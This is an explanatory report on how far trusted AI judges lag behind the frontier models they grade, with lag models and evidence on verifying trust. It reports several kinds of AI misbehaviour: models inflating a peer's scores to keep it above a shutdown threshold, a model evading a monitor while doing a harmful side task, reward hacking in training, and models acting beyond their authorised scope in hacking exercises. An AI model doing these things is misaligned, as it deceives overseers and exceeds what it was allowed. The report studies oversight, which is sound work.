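# How far trusted AI judges lag behind frontier models, and what the lag costs in accuracy

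## What a trusted judge is and why it is older than the model it grades

AI developers increasingly use AI models to grade the output of other AI models. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and testing a new model may require verdicts on many thousands of answers. The grading model is called the judge, and the model it grades is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. In this report, the policy is usually a developer's newest and strongest model.

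A grade is useful only if the judge can tell good work from bad and reports its findings honestly. Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers can count on their most capable models to report honestly, and would instead use judges that there is good reason to trust. These trusted judges are usually older and weaker than the models they grade, and their grades are likely to contain more mistakes as the gap grows.

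### How one model grades another

A judge receives a prompt with the task, the policy's answer and instructions on what to look for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common formats. The judge may write out its reasoning and then score a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It may read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Or it may rate the policy's answer against a reference answer, which helps on factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge is unreliable. The output is then often just "correct" or "incorrect".

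Reference answers matter a good deal for weak judges, because a model that could never solve a research problem in physics may still be able to check whether two final formulas agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the new model's answers on 71 theoretical physics problems with the known solutions. Much of what developers want to know about a new model has no answer key. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, for example, an investigator model put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a separate judge read the transcripts and scored them on several dozen dimensions, such as deception of users or cooperation with misuse.

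Published safety figures can therefore depend directly on a judge's scores. cheema (2026) discusses one such figure, for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A judge rated audit transcripts from 1 to 10 on how far the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test and acting on that, and 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher. A judge that tended to give fives where this one gave sixes would have produced a lower percentage from the same transcripts.

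Developers also use judges in training. The policy writes several answers to a question, the judge grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make answers like the better-graded ones more likely. If the judge gives scores, the score can serve as the reward. For judges that choose between two answers, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines the reward as an answer's average win rate against the others in its group. This method took roughly six times as long as using scores on the same hardware. Grading errors during training change the policy, not just the reported results as in an evaluation.

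*RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that researchers established AI judging as a practical method especially for settings where strong models score weaker ones. In trusted judging, a weaker model scores a stronger one, so the method's good record does not automatically carry over.

### Trust and accuracy

A judge is trusted when there is good evidence that it will not misgrade on purpose. It can still make many unintentional mistakes. Accuracy is a separate property, so a judge that makes few mistakes may still be untrusted.

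Honest judges often disagree. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), three judges from different companies (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) scored about 450 transcripts on a five-point scale. Some gave higher scores than others, but they ranked the answers similarly, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.77. All three rated Claude models above the rest. The Claude judge did so by 0.34 points and the other two by slightly more, so the Claude judge doesn't appear to have favoured Claude models.

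*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models deliberately introduced errors to protect another model without being told to, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes models inflating a peer's scores to keep it above a shutdown threshold. The eight models in that research include all three judges that graded evenly in *Pressure Reveals Character*. Fair grading in one setting is therefore weak evidence of fair grading in a setting where the judge may act to protect another model.

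Some errors are hard to place on either side. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, first under neutral instructions and then with an added sentence about what the scores would lead to. This was either retraining or permanent shutdown of the model being judged if scores were low, or its deployment to millions of users if they were high. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, and a keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

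The softening resembles a judge protecting its peers, but the largest shift came with the promise of deployment, when a careful judge should have become stricter. Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause is a trained habit of avoiding conflict rather than strategy. If they are right, the softening is an inaccuracy rather than a breach of trust, though a developer who read only the verdicts could not tell which it was.

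### The argument from inability

A model's inability to scheme would be good evidence that it will not misgrade on purpose. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this influential argument in the GPT-4-era post *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, and credits the original point to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. He writes that the easiest way to be sure that an AI is not scheming is to note that it is "too dumb to pull that off", and then asks what follows if developers have no other way to be sure.

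The worry behind it is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because this serves some other goal, which it would pursue once it had the opportunity. Good behaviour in tests can't rule this out, since a deceptive model would behave well too. A test of ability can, because a model must be able to reason about strategy and know its own situation to deceive its developers in this way.

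Shlegeris proposes measuring both with something like a multiple-choice quiz. One question might be what share of the code the model writes a human reads before anyone runs it. The developer trains the model on part of the quiz and then tests it on the rest. The training pushes the model towards the right answers, which makes it hard for the model to hide what it can do. A model that still fails very probably cannot plan a deception, so the developer can trust it without knowing anything about its goals.

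This test gives less confidence as models become more capable. A developer relying on it alone will trust its weak models but not its strong ones, however well the strong ones behave. Shlegeris says that a model can be perfectly well aligned and still untrusted, because nobody can rule out the alternative. He thought it less than 50% likely that deceptive alignment would be a notable problem before AI made human labour obsolete, but he still considered it worth planning for.

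Shlegeris says the argument applies only when there is no other reliable evidence, and that progress on other ways of establishing trust would make the distinction obsolete. He leaves open where to set the pass mark. He also notes that the argument assumes a scheming model must think its strategy through in a single forward pass, one run of the network that produces the next fragment of text, because people can read whatever reasoning the model writes down. One reader objected that models trained by reinforcement learning could learn to spread their planning over many passes in a form people cannot follow. Shlegeris agreed that the argument needs developers to avoid such hidden scratchpads.

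A more serious objection is that a model that can't plan deception could still learn it by imitation, because human writing is full of people feigning loyalty. Failing the quiz would then be weaker evidence that a model won't deceive, though imitated deception is presumably cruder and easier to catch than planned deception.

Frontier models have since become so capable that a developer could hardly argue they are too weak to deceive. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task alongside its main one without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in about 25% when the monitor could not. Its success rate hardly changed when the testers switched off its extended reasoning. The test measures the model's ability to do this when instructed, not its inclination to do so. Because the model acted over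 many steps, the test also doesn't isolate what it can do in a single forward pass.

### From weaker to older

The argument doesn't depend on age, since a developer could train a small, weak new model and use it as its judge. But each of a company's flagship models is normally stronger than the last, so the strongest flagship that still counts as too weak to scheme will be a past one. Trust based on other kinds of evidence also leads to an older judge, because gathering the evidence takes time. Newer models keep arriving during the verification time, which is the time from the end of a model's training until its developer accepts it as trusted.

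The lag is the age difference, in months, between the newest trusted judge and the newest policy. For example, the judges Anthropic used on its September 2026 model were Mythos 5, announced on 9 June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*; Opus 4.8, whose system card was published on 28 May; and Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) dates from February.

| Judge | What it graded | Age on 1 September 2026 |
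|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Transcripts of the behavioural audit | Just under 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Training episodes, physics solutions | Just over 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and DRACO (research reports) | About 7 months |

These are the ages of judges in use, which do not exactly measure the lag of trusted judges. A company may keep an old judge because it is cheap, or because changing it would make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Using a model as a judge also does not make it trusted. The ages go out of date quickly. When Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, Mythos 5 became five months older than the newest policy.

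The lag can also be measured in model generations. Mythos 5 is one release behind Mythos 5.1 and two behind Mythos 5.2. This is convenient for discussing one company's models, but version numbers are a marketing decision, so a step from 5 to 5.1 at one company may be larger than a step from 5 to 6 at another.

The capability gap, or difference in ability between the judge and the model it grades, is what matters for grading. Even between the same two models, it varies a great deal from task to task. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks apart. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks from scientific research, the older model scored 24.7% and the newer one 52.6%. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild software from a compiled program and its documentation, the scores were 86.3% and 87.6%. Researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities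 Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, to get a single number that is convenient for projections but hides this variation between tasks.

The capability gap between a trusted judge and the best models depends on how fast models improve, as well as how many months the judge lags behind. Suppose the best models gain 1 point a month on some capability index, and the newest trusted judge is six months behind. The gap is 6 points. If the models gain 3 points a month instead, the same six-month lag produces a gap of 18 points.

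### What the distance costs

The accuracy cost is the grading accuracy a developer loses by using the trusted judge instead of an honest judge as strong as the policy. If the strong judge would grade 92 of 100 answers correctly and the trusted judge would grade 84 correctly (again, invented figures), the accuracy cost is 8 percentage points. The strong honest judge is mostly hypothetical, since a developer that had one and knew it was honest would use it. Researchers can approximate it by having strong models grade answers to questions whose correct answers are known, where any wrong grade, deliberate or not, counts as an error.

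Anthropic ran into a problem of this kind. Before using certain computer-use tasks in training, it tested them on older, less capable models, which missed some of the ways to collect the reward without doing the work. Mythos 5.1 then trained on those tasks. A later audit found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded such hacks or left room for them. Anthropic also blamed its failure to recheck old environments after improving its procedures, so the older models' weakness is only part of the explanation.

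Plain accuracy can mislead when one kind of error is worse than the other, or when bad answers are rare. If only 1 answer in 100 is bad, a judge that approves everything is 99% accurate. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that a judge wrongly flags. Under neutral instructions on the HarmBench benchmark, the three judges that Gupta and colleagues tested flagged between 9.4% and 14.0% of clearly safe answers as unsafe and missed between 4.0% and 26.5% of overtly harmful ones. Size is an imperfect guide to grading accuracy. The largest judge, with 671 billion parameters, had higher rates of both errors than one with 72 billion, though the smaller model had written the safe answers, which may have helped it.

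AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. If a judge gives two correct answers 8 and 6 and two wrong answers 7 and 3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so one judge can be much harsher than another and have the same AUC. This is useful because the choice of judge can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems tested.

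Elo is a rating scale from chess that converts the difference between two players' ratings into a win probability. A player who is *d* points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points, 76% for 200 and 91% for 400. The scale can be applied to grading by treating the judge and the policy as opponents, where the judge wins when it catches a bad answer and the policy wins when the answer gets through. The capability gap is then a rating difference, and at equal ratings the judge catches half of the bad answers.

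## How growth rate and verification time determine the lag

Slow verification always means that the newest trusted judge is old, but the judge falls further behind only under extra conditions, for example when new models finish faster than the testers can clear them. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* argues that AI testing in general is falling further behind, because capabilities are growing rapidly and the capacity to check them is not. For judges, whether the lag grows depends on how the developer organises verification.

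Suppose a developer finishes a new flagship model every *r* months and needs *V* months to verify one, and its best model's capability grows by *g* points a year. The lag is simplest to measure on the day a new policy finishes training, because it then equals the judge's age. The formulas for AI judges here were worked out for this report, not taken from published results. Examples without a named source use the invented values *V* = 6 months, *r* = 3 months and *g* = 12 points a year, or one point a month.

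### Case 1: models verified in parallel

Suppose the developer starts verifying each model as soon as its training ends, and has enough testers to check several models at once. The model from month 0 becomes trusted in month 6 and the model from month 3 in month 9, so trusted judges appear as often as new models do, six months later. When a new policy finishes training in month 24, the newest trusted judge is the model from month 18. In month 48, the newest trusted judge is the model from month 42, so the lag is still six months.

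If verification took seven months, the model from month 18 would not be ready in month 24, and the developer would have to use the one from month 15. On release days, the lag is *V* rounded up to a whole number of release intervals, so it falls between *V* and *V* + *r*. Averaged over all days, the age difference between judge and policy is exactly *V*. The capability gap is about *gV*, with *V* in years, so six months of verification gives a gap of about 12 × 0.5 = 6 points.

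Slower verification makes this gap larger, but the gap stays constant over time. If the developer needed 18 months to verify each model, its judges would remain 18 months and 18 points behind.

Network engineers have studied the same problem under the name "age of information", the time since the newest update to reach a receiver left its source. An update might be a car's report of its position. For judges, we can treat each new model as an update that arrives when the developer accepts it as trusted. *Can Determinacy Minimize Age of Information?* (Talak, Karaman and Modiano, 2018) analyses a system that processes every update separately. With regular updates and fixed processing times, its formulas give an average age of *r*/2 + *V* and a peak of *r* + *V*, or 7.5 and 9 months in the example. Both exceed six months because they count the judge's age on every day, including the months since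 the last policy finished.

Talak and colleagues also prove that fixed processing times give the highest average age of any distribution with the same mean. When the times vary, a newer update can overtake an older one. Suppose half of all models, chosen at random, took two months to verify and the other half took ten. The mean would still be six months, but the judge's average age would fall from 7.5 months to 6, because the developer would often accept a new model while still testing its predecessor.

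### Case 2: one team and a queue

Suppose a single team verifies every model, one at a time and in order. If *V* is no longer than *r*, the team finishes verifying each model before the next one arrives, and the lag stays constant, as it does with parallel verification. If *V* is longer than *r*, a backlog builds up. In the first 24 months of the example, the team verifies four models, the newest of which finished training in month 9, so the lag is 15 months. After 48 months, the team has verified eight models, the newest from month 21, and the lag is 27 months.

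After *t* months the team has verified *t*/*V* models. The first finished training in month 0, so the newest of them finished in month *r*(*t*/*V* − 1). Subtracting this from *t* gives the lag:

*t*(1 − *r*/*V*) + *r*

With these figures, the first term grows by six months a year for as long as the developer continues this way, reaching 12 months after two years. The second term adds one release interval. The formula is exact on days when the team completes a model, and between those days the judge's age is up to *r* months higher.

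The backlog causes the growth. No backlog forms if verification takes six months and models arrive every six months, but one does form if verification takes one month and models arrive every two weeks. With *n* teams, a developer's backlog grows only if *V* > *nr*, so a second team would be just enough to stop the growth in the example.

The March 2026 post *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* gives some reason to expect a queue. Its author thinks human effort is probably the bottleneck in validating models, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started to release models in version steps of 0.1. Frequent small releases shorten *r*. If the developer in the example released a model every six weeks and the team still verified each one, the lag would grow by nine months a year instead of six.

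The team can avoid this by taking the newest model each time it finishes a verification and leaving the others unverified. That model is at most *r* months old when testing begins, so it is at most *V* + *r* months old when the team accepts it. It remains the newest trusted judge for another *V* months, until the team completes its next verification. The lag therefore stays below 2*V* + *r*, or 15 months in the example. In that example, a new model happens to be finished on the day the team becomes free, so the judge's age stays between 6 and 12 months.

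Skipping models works only if the team finishes each verification it starts. If releases came every three months and the team switched to each new model, it would never finish a six-month verification. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where updates arrive at random times and each new one interrupts the last. Some updates then finish because no new one happens to arrive during processing. The average age is *V*e^*ρ*/*ρ*, where *ρ* = *V*/*r* is the average number of arrivals during one processing time. This comes to 22 months in the example, and to 82 months if releases are twice as frequent.

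Irregular timing can also produce a long queue even when the team is fast enough on average. If both arrivals and processing times are random (exponentially distributed, in the standard model), the average age under in-order processing is *V*(1 + 1/*ρ* + *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*)). Suppose verification takes six months on average and a new model appears every 6.7 months on average. The judge's average age is then 61 months, compared with just over nine months if arrivals and verification both followed a fixed schedule. Real development is probably much less erratic than this, but a team that is busy 90% of the time has little time to catch up after a slow verification. Yates and colleagues report that, in the random-timing model, average age is lowest when the processor is idle about 47% of the time.

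### Case 3: each later model takes longer to verify

More capable models may need longer tests. Suppose a model that finishes training at time *s* takes *V*₀ + *βs* months to verify, where *V*₀ is the initial verification time and *β* is the extra time for each month of progress. The developer has enough testers, so there is no queue. The newest trusted judge at time *t* is the model for which

*s* + *V*₀ + *βs* = *t*

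Solving for *s* and subtracting it from *t* gives a lag of (*V*₀ + *βt*)/(1 + *β*), plus up to one release interval if no model finished at exactly the right time.

With *V*₀ = 6 and *β* = 0.5, the model from month 12 takes 12 months to verify and becomes trusted in month 24. The lag is 12 months at that point and 16 months a year later. Each year of progress adds six months to verification time, but the lag grows by only four months per calendar year because the models that become trusted in that year span only eight months of training dates. For any positive *β*, the lag grows by less than a month per month, so the trusted judges keep improving, but more slowly than the policies.

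Some evidence suggests that tests get more expensive as models improve. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) found that doubling the time a human would need for a test task roughly doubled the cost of running an AI model on it. In the trend that Bova used, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months, so the cost of each suitably difficult test would double at about the same rate.

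Verification can cost more without taking longer, because a developer can pay for more computers and run many tests at once. If developers couldn't do this, the lag would grow much faster than the linear formula suggests. For example, if verification started at six months and doubled with every seven months of progress, the model from month 14 would take 24 months to verify and become trusted in month 38. The model from month 21 would take 48 months and become trusted in month 69.

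Developers could also use AI to do the testing. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of using AI to verify AI falls towards zero as computing power grows, which gives firms a strong reason to replace human checkers. But a checker trained on the same data as the AI model it tests is likely to accept that model's plausible falsehoods. Verification would then take less time, but the lag would shrink partly because developers were accepting weaker evidence of trustworthiness.

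### Case 4: trust that depends on inability alone

If a developer trusts only models that are too weak to scheme, it trusts no model above a fixed capability ceiling. If the last flagship under that ceiling finished in month 0, it is still the newest trusted judge in month 24, and the lag is 24 months. The lag grows by a month every month, and the capability gap grows at the full rate *g*.

Adding testers or speeding up tests does not change this, since it only shows sooner that a new model is over the ceiling. The lag in months is also a poor measure here, because a new but weak judge would shorten it without being any closer to the policy in ability.

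In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Shlegeris's prediction that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". If he was right, a developer relying on this argument alone has not been able to add a new flagship to its trusted models since early 2026. In an earlier post, *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, he guessed that when AI is useful enough to make AI companies move ten times faster, untrusted models would be at roughly human level and trusted ones somewhat below it. If the capability ceiling for trusted models stayed fixed, that modest gap would widen as untrusted models improved.

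The ceiling may not be sharp. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* argues that a company is unlikely to announce its first untrusted model, partly because the announcement would be bad publicity and partly because staff will honestly disagree about where trust ends. It predicts a gradual shift from models that people generally trust to models that they generally don't. This would make it harder to say when the gap starts to grow, but once every new model was above the disputed range, the gap would grow at the same rate as it would with a sharp ceiling.

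### Which case applies

The table gives the lag for each way of verifying models, using the same invented figures.

| How the developer establishes trust | Lag after *t* months | Lag after two years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies all models in parallel | Between *V* and *V* + *r* | 6 months | None |
| One team verifies every model in order, with *V* > *r* | *t*(1 − *r*/*V*) + *r* | 15 months | 6 months a year |
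| One team always takes the newest model next | Below 2*V* + *r* | 6 to 9 months | None |
| Verifies in parallel, but later models take longer (*β* = 0.5) | (*V*₀ + *βt*)/(1 + *β*) | 12 months | 4 months a year |
| Relies on inability alone, with the last trusted model from month 0 | *t* | 24 months | 12 months a year |

A developer could face both a queue and longer tests, and the lag would then grow faster than with either one alone.

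The lag also does not show how quickly a developer could recover. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries competing in AI and separates the capability gap and the calendar lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need if the leader stopped. In its example, both countries pause for two years and the gap stays the same, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months because computing power keeps growing.

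The same distinction applies to judges. Suppose the developer in the example stopped training new models after month 24. With parallel verification, its newest model would become trusted six months later. A team verifying models one at a time, in order, would need 30 months to verify the five waiting models, twice its lag of 15 months, but it could trust the newest model in six months by skipping the other four. If verification times grew at *β* = 0.5, verifying the newest model would take 18 months. A developer relying on inability alone would never catch up.

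AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should use AI for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine or more months ago, which would deliberately create a fixed lag. The purpose is to slow AI progress rather than to improve grading, but the lag is calculated the same way as for parallel verification with *V* = 9 months. The proposal also mentions a capability limit, measured on the ECI, as an alternative. If regulators never raised that limit, the gap between the newest models and those allowed to do research would grow indefinitely, as it does when trust depends on inability.

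### When the capability gap stays constant

With parallel verification, the capability gap stays constant if *gV*, the product of growth rate and verification time, does. If growth doubles from 12 to 24 points a year, the developer has to cut verification from six months to three to keep the gap at 6 points. Otherwise, its judges fall further behind in ability because progress is faster, even without a backlog.

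*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this formally for AI research. One rule in the model requires a company to do its research with the AI it had *ℓ* months earlier, which slows research most when capability has recently risen fastest. In the main scenario, which has no such rule, capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and 3 months to cover the second, so an AI that is three months old at the end of this period is half the range behind. When growth changes this quickly, the *g* in *gV* has to be the average rate over the months separating the judge from the policy.

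A developer with a limited number of teams must also prevent a backlog, which requires *V* to be no greater than *nr*. Hiring more teams prevents the backlog but doesn't narrow the gap. Suppose releases become twice as frequent and each brings the same improvement as before, so that *g* doubles and *r* halves. If verification still takes six months, the developer needs twice as many teams to avoid a backlog, and the gap still doubles. If the developer halves the verification time, the gap and the number of teams needed stay the same. When trust depends on inability alone, neither adding teams nor shortening verification helps, and the gap is constant only if the ceiling rises as fast as the models improve.

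Some testing delays shrink automatically when AI progress speeds up. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long testers take to notice that AI has crossed a danger threshold. The sensitivity of the tests can vary with the level of danger. If it is a constant *k*, the chance that testers have still missed the crossing when capability is *d* points past the threshold is e^(−*kd*), and on average they notice it after 1/*k* points. With *k* = 0.5, the average is 2 points, which takes two months if capability grows by 12 points a year and one month if it grows by 24.

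In that model, faster progress shortens the delay in months but leaves the capability gap unchanged, because the delay depends on how far capability has moved rather than on how much time has passed. The model covers detecting danger and leaves out the time needed to build and run the tests. Verifying judges would follow a similar pattern only if verification sped up at the same rate as AI progress, for example because newer models did much of the testing.

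## How long it takes to establish that a model can be trusted

The examples above use a made-up verification time of six months. Real figures are hard to find because developers often publish how long outsiders tested a model before release, but not when the developers themselves began to trust it as a judge. An estimate has to start from the kinds of evidence that could support trust and how long each takes to collect.

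### Showing that a model is too weak to deceive

Developers already use the inability argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Further claims rest on experience with earlier models, the training process and an alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

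METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined a similar question for AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a four-week assessment window and was published about two months later. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. They were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at writing software. METR also found that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, which supports Shlegeris's assumption that a scheming model would have to plan within a single forward pass.

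This evidence transfers poorly to judges. Hiding a large group of agents from investigators takes sustained planning, while a judge can misgrade an answer just by writing a 7 instead of a 4. A dishonest judge would still need some idea of which grades matter and which ones people will check, but that is much easier than hiding the agents. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe without knowing whether it is too weak to misgrade on purpose.

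### Testing how a model behaves

A behavioural audit shows what a model does in situations that its testers thought to create. Developers run many of these tests themselves, but the best-documented durations are for outside testers. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the figures below from system cards and METR reports. The author compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and included only models with a published duration.

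| Model | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days in the system card, three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
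| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these testers tried to certify a model as a trusted judge. SecureBio, for example, ran biology and biosecurity tests on GPT-5.5, which provide very little evidence about whether the model grades honestly.

The windows also reflect how much time testers had before a launch, not how much they needed. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The UK institute had less than a sixth of that for Opus 4.6.

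Important evidence about a model can also appear long after testing ends, as it did for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, both of which Anthropic used as judges on its September 2026 model. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. The company found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

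The problem with Mythos 5 came to light sooner. The UK institute gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August, eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, after it had used Mythos 5 to judge its September audit.

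Neither incident involved grading, so they are weak evidence about how these models behave as judges. But they show that a few days or weeks of testing can miss serious behaviour. A developer that trusted a model after a short audit would need a way to withdraw that trust later, and perhaps to recheck the grades the model had already given.

### Replaying real conversations

In an audit, testers can't think of every situation, and models may notice that a situation is artificial. More testing time doesn't necessarily fix either problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, which addresses both by reusing real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model and removes identifying information and the older model's last response. The new model then writes its own response. Automated graders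 count how often it misbehaves, which gives a forecast of how often it will misbehave after release.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use, and registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcome. Across the GPT-5 models it studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 conversations, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were around ten times larger. For behaviours whose frequency changed a lot between models, the forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

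The models did not seem to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It labelled conventional benchmarks as tests almost every time.

Replaying the work of agents is harder, because an agent may call hundreds of tools whose responses depend on files and websites that have since changed. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents, it had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a classifier trying to tell the sessions apart mistook simulated ones for real ones only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original files and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

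The main weakness is rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in *N* conversations, a random sample of *n* contains at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*n*/*N*)

A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning to recognise misbehaviour, so it would miss some cases if models learned to omit or disguise key steps.

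This kind of evidence could probably be quick to collect. The system only has to be built once, and after that the coverage depends mainly on computing power. Outside testers are at a disadvantage because they lack the private conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 publicly available conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still informative.

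### Inspecting a model's internals

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that suspicion might still be detectable in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these activations that go with deception or with noticing a test. In principle, a probe could distinguish an honest judge from one that acts honestly only while people are watching.

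The UK institute's report on this and other forms of oversight draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and academia. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI's summary of the report, concludes that current techniques largely work well on today's models. Inspecting a model's internals works only as long as people can interpret how the model represents information, which may not be possible with future systems.

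Running an existing probe is fast, but establishing what its readings mean takes much longer. Researchers would ideally calibrate a deception probe on models known to be scheming, but they have to use models they deliberately trained to misbehave. A probe that works on those models might miss deception that arose another way. There is no public figure for how long this validation takes. For now, evidence from a model's internals seems more useful as a check on behavioural evidence than as a sufficient reason to trust a judge.

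### What METR's reviews suggest about V

METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Such a review is closer to verifying a judge than a week of testing is, because the reviewers have to decide whether the developer's whole argument is sound. The reviews are also dated, which allows a rough estimate of *V*.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. It published the review on 8 May, nine weeks after starting and three months after Opus 4.6 was released.

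METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with five employees who had initially given a different answer. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

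METR reached its own conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of research. No team can gather that kind of evidence any faster. The conclusion didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that already existed when METR finished.

Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5. METR published its view of the report's misalignment argument on 20 October, just over three months after 15 July, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report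 was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

For a trusted judge, the second part of that verdict matters more, because trusting a judge requires positive evidence that it won't misgrade on purpose. The reviewers found that Anthropic's evidence about misalignment fell well short.

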